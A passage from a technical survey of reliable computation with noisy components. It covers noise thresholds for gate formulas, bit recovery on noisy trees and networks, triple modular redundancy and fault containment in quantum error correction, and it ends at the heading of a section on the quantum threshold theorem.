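A two-input gate has too few inputs to take a majority vote, but two rows of NAND gates can restore a bit, as in multiplexing. Evans and Pippenger found that the noise threshold for formulas of NAND gates is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.856% (*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, 1998).

A short calculation reproduces this value. If each input is 1 with probability p, the output is 1 with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p²). For some value of p, this output probability equals p. Near that value, the gate multiplies a small deviation by 2(1 − 2ε)p and reverses its sign, so the deviation grows only if this factor exceeds 1. At the threshold, the factor equals 1. If m = 1 − 2ε, these two conditions give 2m² + 2m = 3, so m is (√7 − 1)/2 and ε is (3 − √7)/4.

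Evans and Pippenger's impossibility proof covered only NAND gates and assumed that the inputs to the formula were noisy. Unger removed both restrictions, so the threshold now holds for formulas that mix all 16 two-input gates. This was difficult because a gate can strengthen a signal even when its error rate is above the threshold. In one of Unger's examples, an OR gate with an error rate of 10% receives two wires that each carry a 0 about 80% of the time. Changing the input x shifts the probability of a 0 by 0.1 on each wire and by 0.128 on the gate's output.

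The gain is temporary, because the output carries a 0 only about 61% of the time, and at that level the next OR gate can't produce another gain. Unger therefore multiplies each difference by a weight that is larger when a wire carries one value much more often than the other. In the example, the weighted difference falls from 0.142 to 0.129, and Unger proves that no two-input gate can increase it when gate noise is at or above the threshold.

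The exact noise threshold is unknown for gates with four, six or any larger even number of inputs, according to *On reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas* (Mozeika and Saad, 2012). Mozeika and Saad studied randomly grown formulas of balanced gates, which output 1 for exactly half of their possible input combinations. In these formulas, the noise limit for an even number of inputs is the same as for one input fewer, so four-input gates tolerate no more noise than three-input gates. Unbalanced gates may tolerate more. With two inputs, for example, balanced gates can only copy, invert or compare bits, none of which amplifies a signal, whereas the unbalanced NAND gate tolerates almost 9% noise.

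These thresholds also assume that every gate fails with probability exactly ε, which lets a designer tune the circuit to a known level of noise. According to Shutty and colleagues, Unger (2010) later showed that computation becomes harder if an adversary is allowed to lower the error rates of chosen gates. Making some gates more reliable can disrupt a circuit that depends on all of them having the same error rate.

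### General circuits

The exact threshold for circuits was unknown for every fan-in when Yang reviewed the problem in 2024. *Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (October 2026) still cites the same two bounds for formulas and circuits. Every formula is a circuit, so circuits tolerate at least as much noise as formulas. The circuit threshold therefore lies between 8.9% and 14.6% for two-input gates and between 16.7% and 21.1% for three-input gates. The range narrows as gates take more inputs, since both bounds approach 50%.

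The proofs for formulas don't carry over to circuits, because two inputs to a gate in a circuit may come from the same earlier gate and share its errors. Nobody has shown that a designer can use this sharing to tolerate more noise. Unger conjectures that 8.856% is also the threshold for circuits of two-input gates, and Shutty and colleagues knew of no set of gates for which circuits and formulas have different thresholds.

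### Symbols other than 0 and 1

Tan and colleagues study gates whose wires carry one of q symbols, where a fault replaces the correct symbol with any of the others with equal probability. Wrong copies tend to differ from one another, so the correct symbol can be the most common without being a majority. With ten symbols and an error rate of 80%, the correct one appears 20% of the time and each wrong one only 8.9% of the time, a difference that can be detected with enough copies. As gates take more inputs, the threshold approaches (q − 1)/q, or 90% for ten symbols, where all symbols are equally likely.

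Small gates gain much less. For three-input gates and a prime number q of symbols, Tan and colleagues prove that computation is possible at error rates below (q − 1)/(q(q + 1)). This bound is 1/6 (about 16.7%) for two or three symbols and 13.3% for five. Up to this rate, a vote can strengthen even the faintest signal, but a signal that starts strong can survive more noise. If the number of symbols is very large and ties go to the first input, three-input votes can preserve a symbol at error rates up to 20%.

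The benefit depends on errors being spread across different wrong symbols. If every fault turned a given symbol into the same wrong one, the extra symbols would not help.

A third symbol can also mark a suspected error. A two-input binary gate that receives a 0 and a 1 has to output one of them, whereas a three-symbol gate can output a blank. Suppose the gate passes on a value when both inputs agree or when one is blank, and outputs a blank when they conflict or are both blank. When the signal is weak, a third of the wires are blank. The gate multiplies the small excess of one value over the other by 4/3, and noise multiplies it by 1 − 3ε/2. The two effects cancel when ε is 1/6. Tan and colleagues prove that two-input, three-symbol gates can carry out any binary computation when ε is below 1/6, which is nearly twice the 8.856% threshold for two-input binary gates.

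*Doeblin Curves* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the impossibility argument based on lost information to circuits of q-symbol gates. It measures how much closer together a gate's noise brings a whole set of possible signals, instead of comparing two at a time.

### The cost in gates

The constructions behind the exact thresholds are formulas, so their size grows exponentially with depth, as it does with triplication. Multiplexing can protect a circuit of N gates using only on the order of N log N gates.

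Whether the logarithm is necessary depends on the function. A function's sensitivity, s, is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. The parity function, which computes whether the number of 1s is odd, has sensitivity n because flipping any bit changes the output. Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved that a reliable circuit needs at least on the order of s log s gates. For parity, this is n log n, compared with n − 1 two-input gates without noise, so the logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

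The reason is easiest to see if the wires are noisy. Suppose that m wires carry a given input bit into the circuit, and each independently flips its value with probability ε. They all flip with probability ε^m, and the circuit then behaves exactly as if the bit had the opposite value. To keep this from happening to any of s sensitive bits, sε^m must be small, so m has to grow in proportion to log s. With ε at 1% and a million sensitive bits, three wires per bit would leave an average of about one bit per run completely misread, and four would reduce that to about one bit in every hundred runs. Von Neumann's 20,000 lines per bundle are far above this minimum, so the lower bound explains the logarithm in his result but very little of its size.

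Dobrushin and Ortyukov stated the theorem in 1977. In *On a lower bound for the redundancy of reliable networks* (1991), Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found some steps in the 1977 analysis doubtful. They kept its outline but replaced those steps, and so proved the result for parity. Gács and Gál then proved the general version, which is stated in terms of a function's sensitivity.

Part of the cost comes from the fixed wiring of a circuit. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2026) considers a perfect computer that reads its input through noisy queries and can repeat them. Parity still takes of order n log n queries. OR also has sensitivity n, because flipping any bit changes the output when all of them are 0, but it takes only of order n queries if the computer can choose each one based on earlier answers. It can then concentrate its repetitions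 on the bits that look like 1s. The paper's general lower bound replaces sensitivity with influence, the average number of bits whose flipping would change the output on a random input. Influence is n for parity and close to zero for a large OR.

Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that almost all Boolean functions need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy, rather than a logarithmic factor. This is compatible with the lower bound because a typical function already needs a huge number of gates without noise. A random function of 30 variables takes tens of millions of gates, while its sensitivity is at most 30. The result helps little in practice, since the functions people want to compute, such as sums and comparisons, have much smaller circuits than a typical function.

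The lower bound for parity also includes the overhead of getting unprotected bits safely into the circuit. In *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, Krishna and Zémor (2025) ask whether the overhead could be constant if the data arrived in an error-correcting code and stayed in it. They consider a code that stores K bits in n physical bits, with any two codewords differing in at least d places. The computation consists of CNOT gates, each of which flips one encoded bit if another is 1. If a circuit of fixed depth can perform each of these gates, then K is at most of order n/d^(1/q), where q is a constant that depends on the depth, so the number of physical bits per encoded bit must grow as the code protects against more errors.

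The proof uses the fact that flipping one encoded bit changes at least d physical bits. In a shallow circuit, each of those changes depends on only a few physical bits of the input, so many separate small groups of physical bits must each reveal the controlling bit. Coding theorists already knew that codes with this property are inefficient. Deeper circuits avoid the limit, but they use extra time instead of extra space. The theorem applies to linear codes and to a simplified setting in which the encoded gates run one at a time and the overhead of error correction is ignored.

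A computation with redundancy can still use fewer resources than one without it. An unprotected computation of N gates needs gate error rates of about 1/N. If the resources needed for a gate were proportional to 1/ε, where ε is its error rate, the whole computation would need on the order of N² resources, compared with N log N for a protected version built from noisier gates. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) credits earlier work with showing that repeated triplication could save resources in principle. Its own design uses correction circuits of fixed depth, which keep the overhead logarithmic and make it possible to calculate the constants.

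## Recovering one bit from a noisy tree or network

Evans and Schulman's bound on gate noise comes from adding up the information that reaches a circuit's output along every path. The same sum gives the answer to a simpler problem, whether an observer at the far end of a branching network can recover a single bit sent from the start. If every node passes the bit to three others, the observer can succeed at any distance as long as each link flips the bit less than 21.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote at each level works only up to 16.7%. Networks whose branches merge need far fewer nodes, because they can correct errors along the way.

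### Copies and noise on a tree

The root of a tree holds a random bit and sends a copy to each of its d children. Each child sends the bit it received to d children of its own, and so on. Every link flips its bit with probability δ, independently of the others. An observer knows the shape of the tree but sees only the bits at level n, the leaves, and must guess the root's bit. Recovery is possible if the observer can keep the chance of error below some fixed number less than ½, however large n is.

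In *Survey: Information flow on trees*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel traces this model to genetics, communication theory and statistical physics. Geneticists use it to describe how a trait passes from an ancestor to its descendants with occasional mutations. It also resembles an instruction passing down through layers of people or AI agents.

Each leaf sits at the end of a chain of n relays, so its correlation with the root is only λ^n, where λ = 1 − 2δ. But there are d^n leaves, and we can find when their number makes up for the noise by analyzing a simple vote among them. Let each bit be +1 or −1, and let S be the sum of the leaves. If the root is +1, each leaf is λ^n on average, so the mean of S is d^n λ^n.

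The spread of S is harder to work out because leaves with a common ancestor share its errors. Pick one leaf. Among the others, d^j − d^(j−1) are related to it through an ancestor j levels up. The path between two such leaves has 2j links, so the average of their product is λ^(2j). Adding this up over all pairs gives

mean of S² = d^n [1 + Σ (d^j − d^(j−1)) λ^(2j)], summed over j from 1 to n.

Now let r = d(1 − 2δ)², and let R be the square of the mean of S divided by the mean of S². Then

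R = r^n / [1 + (1 − 1/d)(r + r² + … + r^n)].

If r is greater than 1, the top and bottom grow at the same rate, and R settles at d(r − 1)/((d − 1)r). If r is 1 or less, R falls to zero. Mossel uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to turn such a ratio into a guarantee, which implies that the best guess is wrong with probability at most (1 − R)/2. Recovery is therefore possible whenever

d(1 − 2δ)² > 1.

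This is the Kesten–Stigum condition, which comes from 1966 work on branching processes. Solving for δ gives a critical flip rate of ½(1 − 1/√d), which is 14.6% for two children per node, 21.1% for three and 45% for a hundred.

The following table lists how many standard deviations the average vote lies from zero for a tree with three children per node.

| Level | δ = 10% | δ = 20% | δ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
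| 1 | 2.31 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 1.60 | 0.36 | 0.0004 |

At 20%, just below the critical rate, the vote stays slightly better than chance at any depth. R settles at 1/9, so the best guess is wrong at most 44.4% of the time. At 25%, the advantage over chance disappears as depth increases.

### Why no decoder can do better

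For symmetric bits on regular trees, when a majority vote of the leaves fails, so does every other method, including those that use the leaves' positions as well as their sum. Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov proved this in 1995. Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman extended the result in 2000 to irregular trees, replacing d with the branching number, a measure of a tree's average growth. Mossel calls it surprising that a plain majority vote has the same threshold as the best possible decoder.

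Evans and his co-authors prove that all the leaves together carry no more information about the root than the sum of what each carries alone. A single leaf carries at most (1 − 2δ)^(2n) bits, so the total is at most d^n(1 − 2δ)^(2n), or r^n. When r is below 1, this bound goes to zero as n grows.

Evans and Schulman's limit for circuits has the same form because it comes from counting paths into an output instead of out of a root, with the same loss at each step. The limit is exact for a tree because an error-free observer sees the leaves directly and can weigh them all together. A circuit has to combine its signals with noisy gates and deliver the result on one wire, so formulas have a lower threshold.

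Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on trees near criticality*, give a short proof that also covers r = 1. Suppose the leaves below each child reveal that child's bit exactly with probability x and otherwise reveal nothing. For a given amount of information, as they measure it, no other kind of evidence is more useful. The noisy link reduces x to at most (1 − 2δ)²x, so d children together give the parent at most

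1 − (1 − (1 − 2δ)²x)^d.

This curve starts at zero with slope r and bends downwards. If r is at most 1, zero is its only fixed point, and the information shrinks to zero as the tree gets deeper.

Just below the critical rate, recovery is possible, but the leaves carry little information about the root. For a binary tree, bounds proved by Gu and his co-authors imply that the leaves carry roughly 0.08 to 0.14 bits about the root when δ is one percentage point below critical.

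### Voting level by level

An observer can also use recursive majority, which works upwards from the leaves and estimates each node's bit by a majority vote among the estimates for its children. This method has a lower threshold. Each noisy link weakens an estimate as much as a gate with error rate δ would, so von Neumann's calculation for majority gates applies, and the limit for three children is again 1/6. For any odd number of children, the threshold matches the one Evans and Schulman found for formulas.

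When δ is between 16.7% and 21.1%, the best decoder can still guess the root's bit from the leaves of a three-way tree better than chance, but recursive majority approaches chance as the tree gets deeper. At δ = 20%, its advantage over chance shrinks by at least a tenth per level. After 50 levels it is wrong at least 49.7% of the time, compared with at most 44.4% for the best decoder.

Recursive majority discards the margin of each vote. A 3–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote, but both send the same bit up the tree, whereas a count of all the leaves keeps the margins until the end. According to Mossel, the threshold remains strictly below the critical rate even if each vote covers the descendants a fixed number of levels below, with each node still storing one bit. Yuval Peres conjectured that this stays true if each node may store any fixed number of bits.

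Parsimony, a method popular in biology, has a similar weakness. It looks for the family history with the fewest mutations, and on a binary tree it leaves a node undecided when its two children disagree. The undecided state acts like the blank symbol in Tan and colleagues' two-input gates and gives the same gain of 4/3 per level. Parsimony therefore fails once δ reaches 12.5%, although it is possible to infer the root from the leaves better than chance up to 14.6%.

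*How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) reports that recursive majority falls short of the best decoder by a factor of √(2/π) on trees with many children per node. Recursive majority therefore requires links whose correlation, 1 − 2δ, is about 25% higher.

According to the same paper, though, recursive majority recovers the root below a certain error rate even if an adversary controls whole subtrees. A plain count of the leaves is much easier to overturn, because its average margin at level n is only (1 − 2δ)^n of the leaves. With δ at 10%, the margin at level 20 is 1.15%. On a three-way tree, an adversary who controls one subtree that starts four levels below the root holds 1.23% of the leaves, enough to reverse an average margin. Under recursive majority, that subtree's two siblings can outvote it at their parent.

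### More than two symbols

Suppose each node carries one of q symbols. A child copies its parent's symbol with probability λ and otherwise draws one of the q symbols at random. The Kesten–Stigum condition is again dλ² > 1, where λ is 1 − 2δ if there are two symbols. With more symbols, the best decoder can sometimes succeed even when this condition fails.

The condition remains exact for an observer who sees only the census, the number of leaves that carry each symbol. *Information flow on trees* proves that, for any number of symbols, the census gives no information about the root in the limit when dλ² is below 1. An observer who sees the whole arrangement can also use the symbols' positions. For example, if the same rare symbol appears in two separate branches below a node, that node probably carried it. *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels*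 (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) mentions an extreme case in which recovery is possible even though the quantity that plays the role of λ is zero.

Noise at the leaves can destroy the information in their arrangement. Janson and Mossel studied robust reconstruction, in which the observer also sees each leaf through noise. For a fixed set of symbols and heavy leaf noise, the recovery threshold is again the Kesten–Stigum value.

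Whether the condition is exact for full reconstruction depends on the number of symbols. Borgs and colleagues proved that it is exact for bits whose two values have slightly different flip rates, the first new exact threshold in about a decade. Sly then showed that on regular trees it is exact for three symbols if d is large enough, but not for five or more. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, Sly and Sohn, 2022) extended these results to random trees and settled much of the four-symbol case. With four symbols, the condition is exact when nodes have enough children, but not when children tend to differ from their parents and the average number of children is below about 22 (24 for regular trees).

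As the number of symbols grows without limit, the condition relaxes to dλ > 1. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (Lee, 2026) explains that this happens because two random draws almost never produce the same symbol. Any symbol that appears in two branches below a node must then have come from that node, and the observer only needs some unbroken lines of copying to reach the leaves. With three children per node, links may replace the symbol up to 67% of the time, compared with 42% under the Kesten–Stigum condition. Lee also proves that noise on the leaves doesn't reduce the best decoder's accuracy in this limit if the tree is deep enough and the errors are spread thinly over many wrong symbols.

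Even with two symbols, the condition isn't always exact when one fault can affect several children together. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (Gu, 2026) studies trees in which each group of siblings either copies the parent or receives random bits. It gives a computer-assisted proof that the corresponding condition is exact for groups of two or three siblings at every noise level. Earlier work had shown that it isn't exact for groups of six or more when the signal is weak.

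### Networks whose branches merge

Each node in a tree receives one bit from one parent and can only copy it, because it has no other bit to compare it with. A flip near the root therefore spreads to the whole subtree below. Errors can be corrected only at the leaves, and this requires an enormous number of leaves. If nodes receive bits from several parents, they can correct errors at every layer.

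*Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) analyzes networks in which each node picks a fixed number of parents at random from the layer above, receives a copy of each parent's bit that is flipped with probability δ, and outputs the majority. With three parents per node, an observer can recover the source bit from any layer if δ is below 1/6 and layer k has at least a constant times log k nodes. Above 1/6, these majority networks lose the bit unless their layers grow exponentially.

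A network needs far fewer nodes than a tree. With δ at 10%, a tree needs a branching number above 1.56, which means about 10^194 nodes at level 1,000. For a network with three parents per node, the constant in the proof is about 860, so about 6,000 nodes are enough at layer 1,000 and 12,000 at layer one million.

The threshold is 1/6 because the recursion again has the same structure as von Neumann's, although he started with many perfect copies of a bit and used noisy gates, while this network starts with one copy and has noisy links and perfect gates. At δ = 10%, a layer that is mostly right leads to layers in which about 94% of the nodes hold the source bit. Random fluctuations could still make most of a layer wrong, but the chance of this falls exponentially with the layer's width, so logarithmic growth in width keeps the total risk small over infinitely many layers.

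Much narrower layers can't preserve the source bit, whatever rule the nodes use. A link that flips its bit with probability δ behaves exactly like one that, with probability 2δ, replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss. A layer of L nodes has dL incoming links, and with probability (2δ)^(dL) all of them carry fresh coin tosses, which erases the source bit. If L is at most log k/(d log(1/2δ)), this probability is at least 1/k at layer k. The sum of 1/k over all layers is infinite, so some layer is certain to erase the bit. If every node may receive bits from the entire previous layer, the necessary width drops to the order of √(log k).

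With two parents per node, alternating layers of AND and OR gates preserve the bit when δ is below 8.9%, which is also the threshold for formulas of NAND gates. Makur and his co-authors left open whether some other rule could tolerate more noise than majority in networks of logarithmic width. For three parents, Evans and Schulman's argument rules out recovery only when δ is above 21.1%. An observer who looks at a single node can't recover the bit when δ is 1/6 or more and layers grow slowly, since that would contradict the exact threshold for formulas of three-input gates.

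Random wiring makes proofs easier, but building a network requires a specific plan. The paper gives one based on expander graphs, networks with few links per node in which any small set of nodes connects to almost as many different nodes in the next layer as its links allow. A few wrong nodes therefore can't concentrate their links on the same successors and outvote the correct nodes. For any δ below ½, such a network of logarithmic width preserves the bit if each node has enough parents. The proof requires more than a million parents per node even when the noise is low, so it shows that such a network is possible but doesn't give a practical design.

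### Grids that forget

Merging helps only if the wiring combines bits whose errors are sufficiently independent. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, studied a triangular grid whose layer k has k + 1 nodes. Each node sends its bit to two neighbouring nodes in the next layer, and each node away from the edges combines the two bits it receives. Although these layers are far wider than log k, the grid loses the source bit at any noise level above zero if the combining nodes all use AND or all use XOR.

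For AND, the proof compares two copies of the grid with the same noise, one starting from source bit 0 and the other from source bit 1. The copies eventually become identical, and from that layer on, the source bit cannot be recovered.

Makur and his co-authors conjecture that every two-input rule fails on this grid if all the nodes use the same one. Apart from AND and XOR, two essentially different rules remain. For NAND, they reduced the problem to finding a certain kind of function, and they found one by computer search at every noise level they tried, from 0.01% upwards. But in a randomly wired network, NAND nodes can preserve a bit at up to 8.9% noise.

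Each layer of this grid is a line of nodes, and errors on a line are hard to recognize. A node at the end of a long run of wrong values has right values on one side and wrong values on the other, and nothing local distinguishes them. In a two-dimensional layer, an island of wrong values has corners, where a suitable voting rule can outvote the errors and shrink the island. Three-dimensional grids, whose layers are two-dimensional, are therefore conjectured to preserve the bit when the noise is low. Majority nodes are the natural candidate because they turn the grid into a version of Toom's rule, a cellular automaton known to retain its starting state despite noise.

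In *Gaussian Broadcast on Grids*, Jiradilok and Mossel (2024) solved a related model exactly and got a different answer. Each node holds a real number instead of a bit, and averages its parents' values after random noise is added to them. A signal from a single source fades in every dimension, but slowly. In the two-dimensional grid, if the source and the noise have equal variance, the best possible correlation with the source is 0.39 after 100 layers, 0.13 after 10,000 and 0.04 after a million. Averaging reduces noise, but unlike a majority vote it never pulls a drifting value back to 0 or 1, so the result doesn't refute the conjecture for majority nodes.

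## Keeping one fault from spreading to many components

An expander network preserves a bit because a few wrong nodes can't corrupt most of the next layer. A reliable computer needs a similar guarantee for each of its parts, including the parts that correct errors. Redundancy helps because the circuit then fails only if two faults happen together, which has probability of order ε² instead of ε. If one component's fault can damage two copies of the same bit, that component alone adds a term of order ε to the failure probability, and the protected circuit is no more reliable than a single component, however many copies it holds.

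A fault-tolerant design allows one fault to cause at most one error in each block, the group of components that together hold one encoded bit. A code that corrects one error per block can then correct the errors from any single fault. Errors may spread between blocks, because the code corrects each block separately, but they must not spread within a block.

In *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill turn the rule into conditions on each part of the design. A fault-free gate that receives one error may leave at most one error in each output block. The same limit applies to a gate or correction step that has one fault but receives error-free data. A fault-free correction step must remove a single error.

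### One voter or three

The simplest example is triplication, which engineers call triple modular redundancy. The copied module may be anything from a gate to a whole computer, and the part that takes the majority is called a voter. Let p be the probability that a module fails and v the probability that a voter fails. With one voter, the result is wrong if the voter fails or if two modules fail together, so the failure probability is about

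v + 3p².

The single voter breaks the rule, since its fault alone is enough to spoil the result.

The remedy is to use three voters. Each receives the outputs of all three modules and feeds one of the three modules in the next section of the machine. A voter and the module it feeds form a channel, which fails with probability about p + v. Two channels have to fail before the next set of voters gets the wrong majority, so the failure probability is about

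3(p + v)².

If p is 1% and v is 0.1%, this is 0.036%, compared with 0.13% for a single voter.

The difference grows with the number of sections. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered a computer that must run for as long as its average time to failure. Without redundancy, it has a 36.8% chance of lasting that long. They assumed that each voter is 99.9% reliable over that period and divided the computer into equal sections, each with its own voters. The table applies their formula to three voters per section and adds the corresponding figures for one voter per section.

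| Sections | Chance of success, one voter per section | Chance of success, three voters per section | Equipment needed with three voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 30.6% | 3.0 times |
| 10 | 76.5% | 76.9% | 3.0 times |
| 67 | 89.5% | 95.2% | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 | 36.7% | 98.8% | 6.0 times |

Triplicating the whole computer as one section makes it less reliable, because each copy is more likely to fail than to survive. Smaller sections help, but with one voter per section the chance of success never gets much above 90%, and with 1,000 voters it falls back to that of the unprotected machine. With three voters per section, reliability keeps improving as sections shrink, until a module is no larger than its voter and half of the equipment is voters. Most of the benefit comes much earlier, when the voters add little to the equipment needed for the three copies.

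A fault is harder to contain in a component that feeds many others. Lyons and Vanderkulk give the example of a triplicated clock that sends timing pulses to many modules. If three shared voters distribute the pulses, a fault in one voter causes only one error in each group of three modules. This obeys the rule, but it leaves every group without a spare, so one more failure in either remaining channel stops the machine. Separate voters at each module avoid this, but there are many more voters that can fail. In one case Lyons and Vanderkulk worked out, separate voters were better only if a shared voter was at least 3.5 times as likely to fail as one of the smaller, separate voters.

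### Isolation in engineered systems

The formula 3(p + v)² assumes that a fault in one channel stays there, so engineers also have to separate the channels physically. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes layouts that keep copies of the same logic apart on a chip, so that radiation striking one spot does not hit them all. It lists upsets that flip several bits at once as an unsolved problem for chips with features smaller than 28 nanometres. Some systems also triplicate the power supply, the input and output circuits and the software, since anything the copies share can be a single point of failure. These measures do not prevent faults that affect every copy wherever it is, such as a mistake in a common design.

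The guidance computer of the Saturn V rocket used triplicated logic, divided into seven modules with voters between them. According to NASA, this made the logic about 20 times more reliable than a single copy over a 250-hour mission and required about 3.5 times as many components.

However, voting also hides the faults it corrects. If one copy had already failed before launch, the module would have needed both of the others to work, making it less reliable than a single copy. The computer therefore had detectors that signaled ground equipment whenever the inputs to a voter disagreed.

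Permanent failures cause the same problem on long missions. For modules with a constant failure rate, triplication is less reliable than a single copy after about 69% of a module's average lifetime. One fix is to switch off a good copy along with the first failed one, so that the module continues on a single copy instead of needing both remaining copies to work. Triplication also adds weight, volume and power consumption, and a designer can sometimes get more reliability by spending the same resources on one better computer.

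### How a helper qubit spreads a fault

Even a quantum gate that works perfectly can spread errors in both directions between its qubits. A qubit can suffer a bit flip, which exchanges 0 and 1, or a phase flip, which reverses the sign of the 1 part of a superposition. A CNOT gate flips its target qubit if its control qubit is 1, so a bit flip on the control spreads to the target. A phase flip on the target spreads back to the control, because a change of basis turns phase flips into bit flips and swaps the roles of the control and target.

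This makes error correction dangerous. Reading the data qubits directly would destroy their superposition, so the computer measures only checks, such as whether the number of 1s among certain qubits is even. Andrew Steane's seven-qubit code holds one encoded qubit and corrects any single error, using six checks on four qubits each.

The obvious way to measure such a check is to set one helper qubit to 0, apply a CNOT from each of the four data qubits to the helper in turn, and read the helper. However, if the helper suffers a phase flip after the second CNOT, the third and fourth CNOTs carry the flip back to two data qubits. The block then has two errors, but its code can correct only one. As *Threshold Estimate for Fault Tolerant Quantum Computation* points out, the chance of damaging several qubits in this way is of order ε, so the correction step loses the advantage of the code.

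### Three ways to measure errors safely

In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (1996), Shor solved the problem by giving each data qubit in a check its own helper. The four helpers start in a cat state, an equal superposition of all 0s and all 1s. Rotating each helper turns this into a superposition of all strings with an even number of 1s. A CNOT from each data qubit to its helper then makes the number of 1s odd if the check has failed. Reading the helpers reveals the result of the check and nothing else about the data. Since each helper interacts with only one data qubit, r faults during the measurement put at most r errors into the block.

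A simple circuit prepares the cat state by copying one qubit to the others, but a fault halfway through can produce a superposition of 0011 and 1100, which would put two errors into the data. To prevent this, the computer compares pairs of helpers before using the state and discards it if they differ. Some faults still give a wrong reading without harming the data, so the computer repeats the checks on the data, for example until it gets the same results twice in a row.

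Researchers are still looking for better ways to prepare these states. *Optimizing Fault-tolerant Cat State Preparation* (2026) describes a search for circuits in which a test detects any combination of up to t faults that would leave more than t errors.

Steane's method replaces the cat states with a whole helper block, encoded in the same code as the data. Seven CNOTs, one for each position, copy any bit flips in the data onto the helper block, and measuring that block gives every bit-flip check at once. The helper starts in an encoded superposition of 0 and 1 that the CNOTs leave unchanged, so the measurement reveals nothing about the encoded data. A second block, with the CNOTs reversed, collects the phase flips. One round is enough because a fault that causes a wrong reading can cause a wrong correction only at the position it has already damaged. The method works for codes that check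 bit flips and phase flips separately.

Emanuel Knill's method works for a wider class of codes and uses quantum teleportation. The computer prepares two entangled helper blocks and measures the data block jointly with one of them. The encoded data then reappears in the other helper block, and the same measurement results show which errors to correct.

*An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2009) explains why Steane's and Knill's error-correction methods have largely replaced Shor's. Both perform most of their operations on helper blocks whose correct state is known in advance, so the computer can test these blocks thoroughly and throw away bad ones before they touch the data.

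The calculation that decides which qubits to correct could also be a single point of failure. Aliferis and his co-authors assume that an ordinary computer does it without error. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* instead uses the same solution as three voters and repeats the calculation separately for each qubit, so a fault in one calculation can misdirect only one correction.

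### Transversal gates and the Eastin–Knill theorem

Gates that compute on encoded data must also satisfy the rule. The easiest way is to make them transversal, which means that each qubit in a block interacts only with the qubits in the same position in other blocks. In the seven-qubit code, seven CNOTs between matching positions perform a CNOT on the encoded qubits. An error in position 3 of one block can then spread only to position 3 of the other. Von Neumann's multiplexing used the same layout.

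The positions have to match, although any one-to-one pairing would be safe for a single gate. If one gate carried an error from position 3 of the first block to position 5 of the second, a later gate could carry it back to position 5 of the first block, which would then have errors at positions 3 and 5.

Eastin and Knill (2008), in *Restrictions on Transversal Encoded Quantum Gate Sets*, proved that if a code can detect any error on a single qubit, its transversal gates can't form a universal set, meaning one that can approximate every quantum operation. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives the basic idea. A transversal gate that does almost nothing is nearly the same as a combination of tiny errors on individual qubits. The code detects such errors, so they can't turn one encoded state into another. Any transversal gate close to doing nothing must therefore leave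 the encoded data unchanged. It follows that gates with different effects on the data can't be arbitrarily similar to one another, and that only a finite number of different effects are possible.

The seven-qubit code, for example, lacks a transversal T gate, which rotates a qubit's phase by 45 degrees. The usual solution is to build the rotation into a helper block, test the block, connect it to the data with transversal CNOTs, and then measure the helper block. Half the time, this rotates the data by 45 degrees as intended. Otherwise, it rotates the data by the same amount in the wrong direction, which is corrected with a 90-degree rotation that this code can do transversally. Eastin and Knill's theorem does not rule this out because it covers only reversible gates, not measurements.

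The theorem also assumes that the code detects errors perfectly. In an example from *A new approximate Eastin-Knill theorem* (Alexander, 2025), 100 three-level particles hold one qubit and allow a universal set of transversal gates, but when one particle is lost, recovery fails with probability 0.5%.

### Counting harmful pairs

Once no single fault can cause a failure, a designer can estimate reliability by counting pairs of faults. In triple modular redundancy with three voters, each section has six components in three channels. Of the 15 possible pairs, three lie within one channel and do no harm. If every component fails with probability ε, the section fails with probability about 12ε², which matches 3(p + v)² when p = v = ε. In general, a module with A harmful pairs of locations fails with probability about Aε². A code that corrects t errors per block raises the exponent to t + 1, because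 failure then takes t + 1 faults.

Aliferis and his co-authors did this count for a CNOT on the seven-qubit code. Their module contains the encoded gate, the correction steps after it and the correction steps before it. It has to include the earlier steps because a fault there can leave one error in a block, and a fault in the gate can then add a second. A location is any place where a fault can occur, including a qubit that is waiting. With 142 locations in each of the four correction steps and seven in the gate, the module has 575 locations and 165,025 pairs. A computer search found that 35,235 of these pairs are harmful. Allowing for three or more faults, the failure probability is at most about

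35,235ε² + 31,519,775ε³.

If ε is one in a million, the encoded gate's failure rate is about one in 28 million, making it 28 times more reliable than a bare gate. If ε is one in 100,000, it is only 2.8 times more reliable, and the advantage disappears when ε reaches about one in 36,000. Below that rate, designers can nest modules inside one another to repeat the gain.

Containment requires much more overhead here than in the Saturn V. One CNOT becomes 291 locations, counting the gate itself and only the correction steps that follow it. Seven of these locations carry out the gate, and about half of the rest prepare helper blocks. The count excludes blocks that the computer tests and throws away.

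## The quantum threshold theorem

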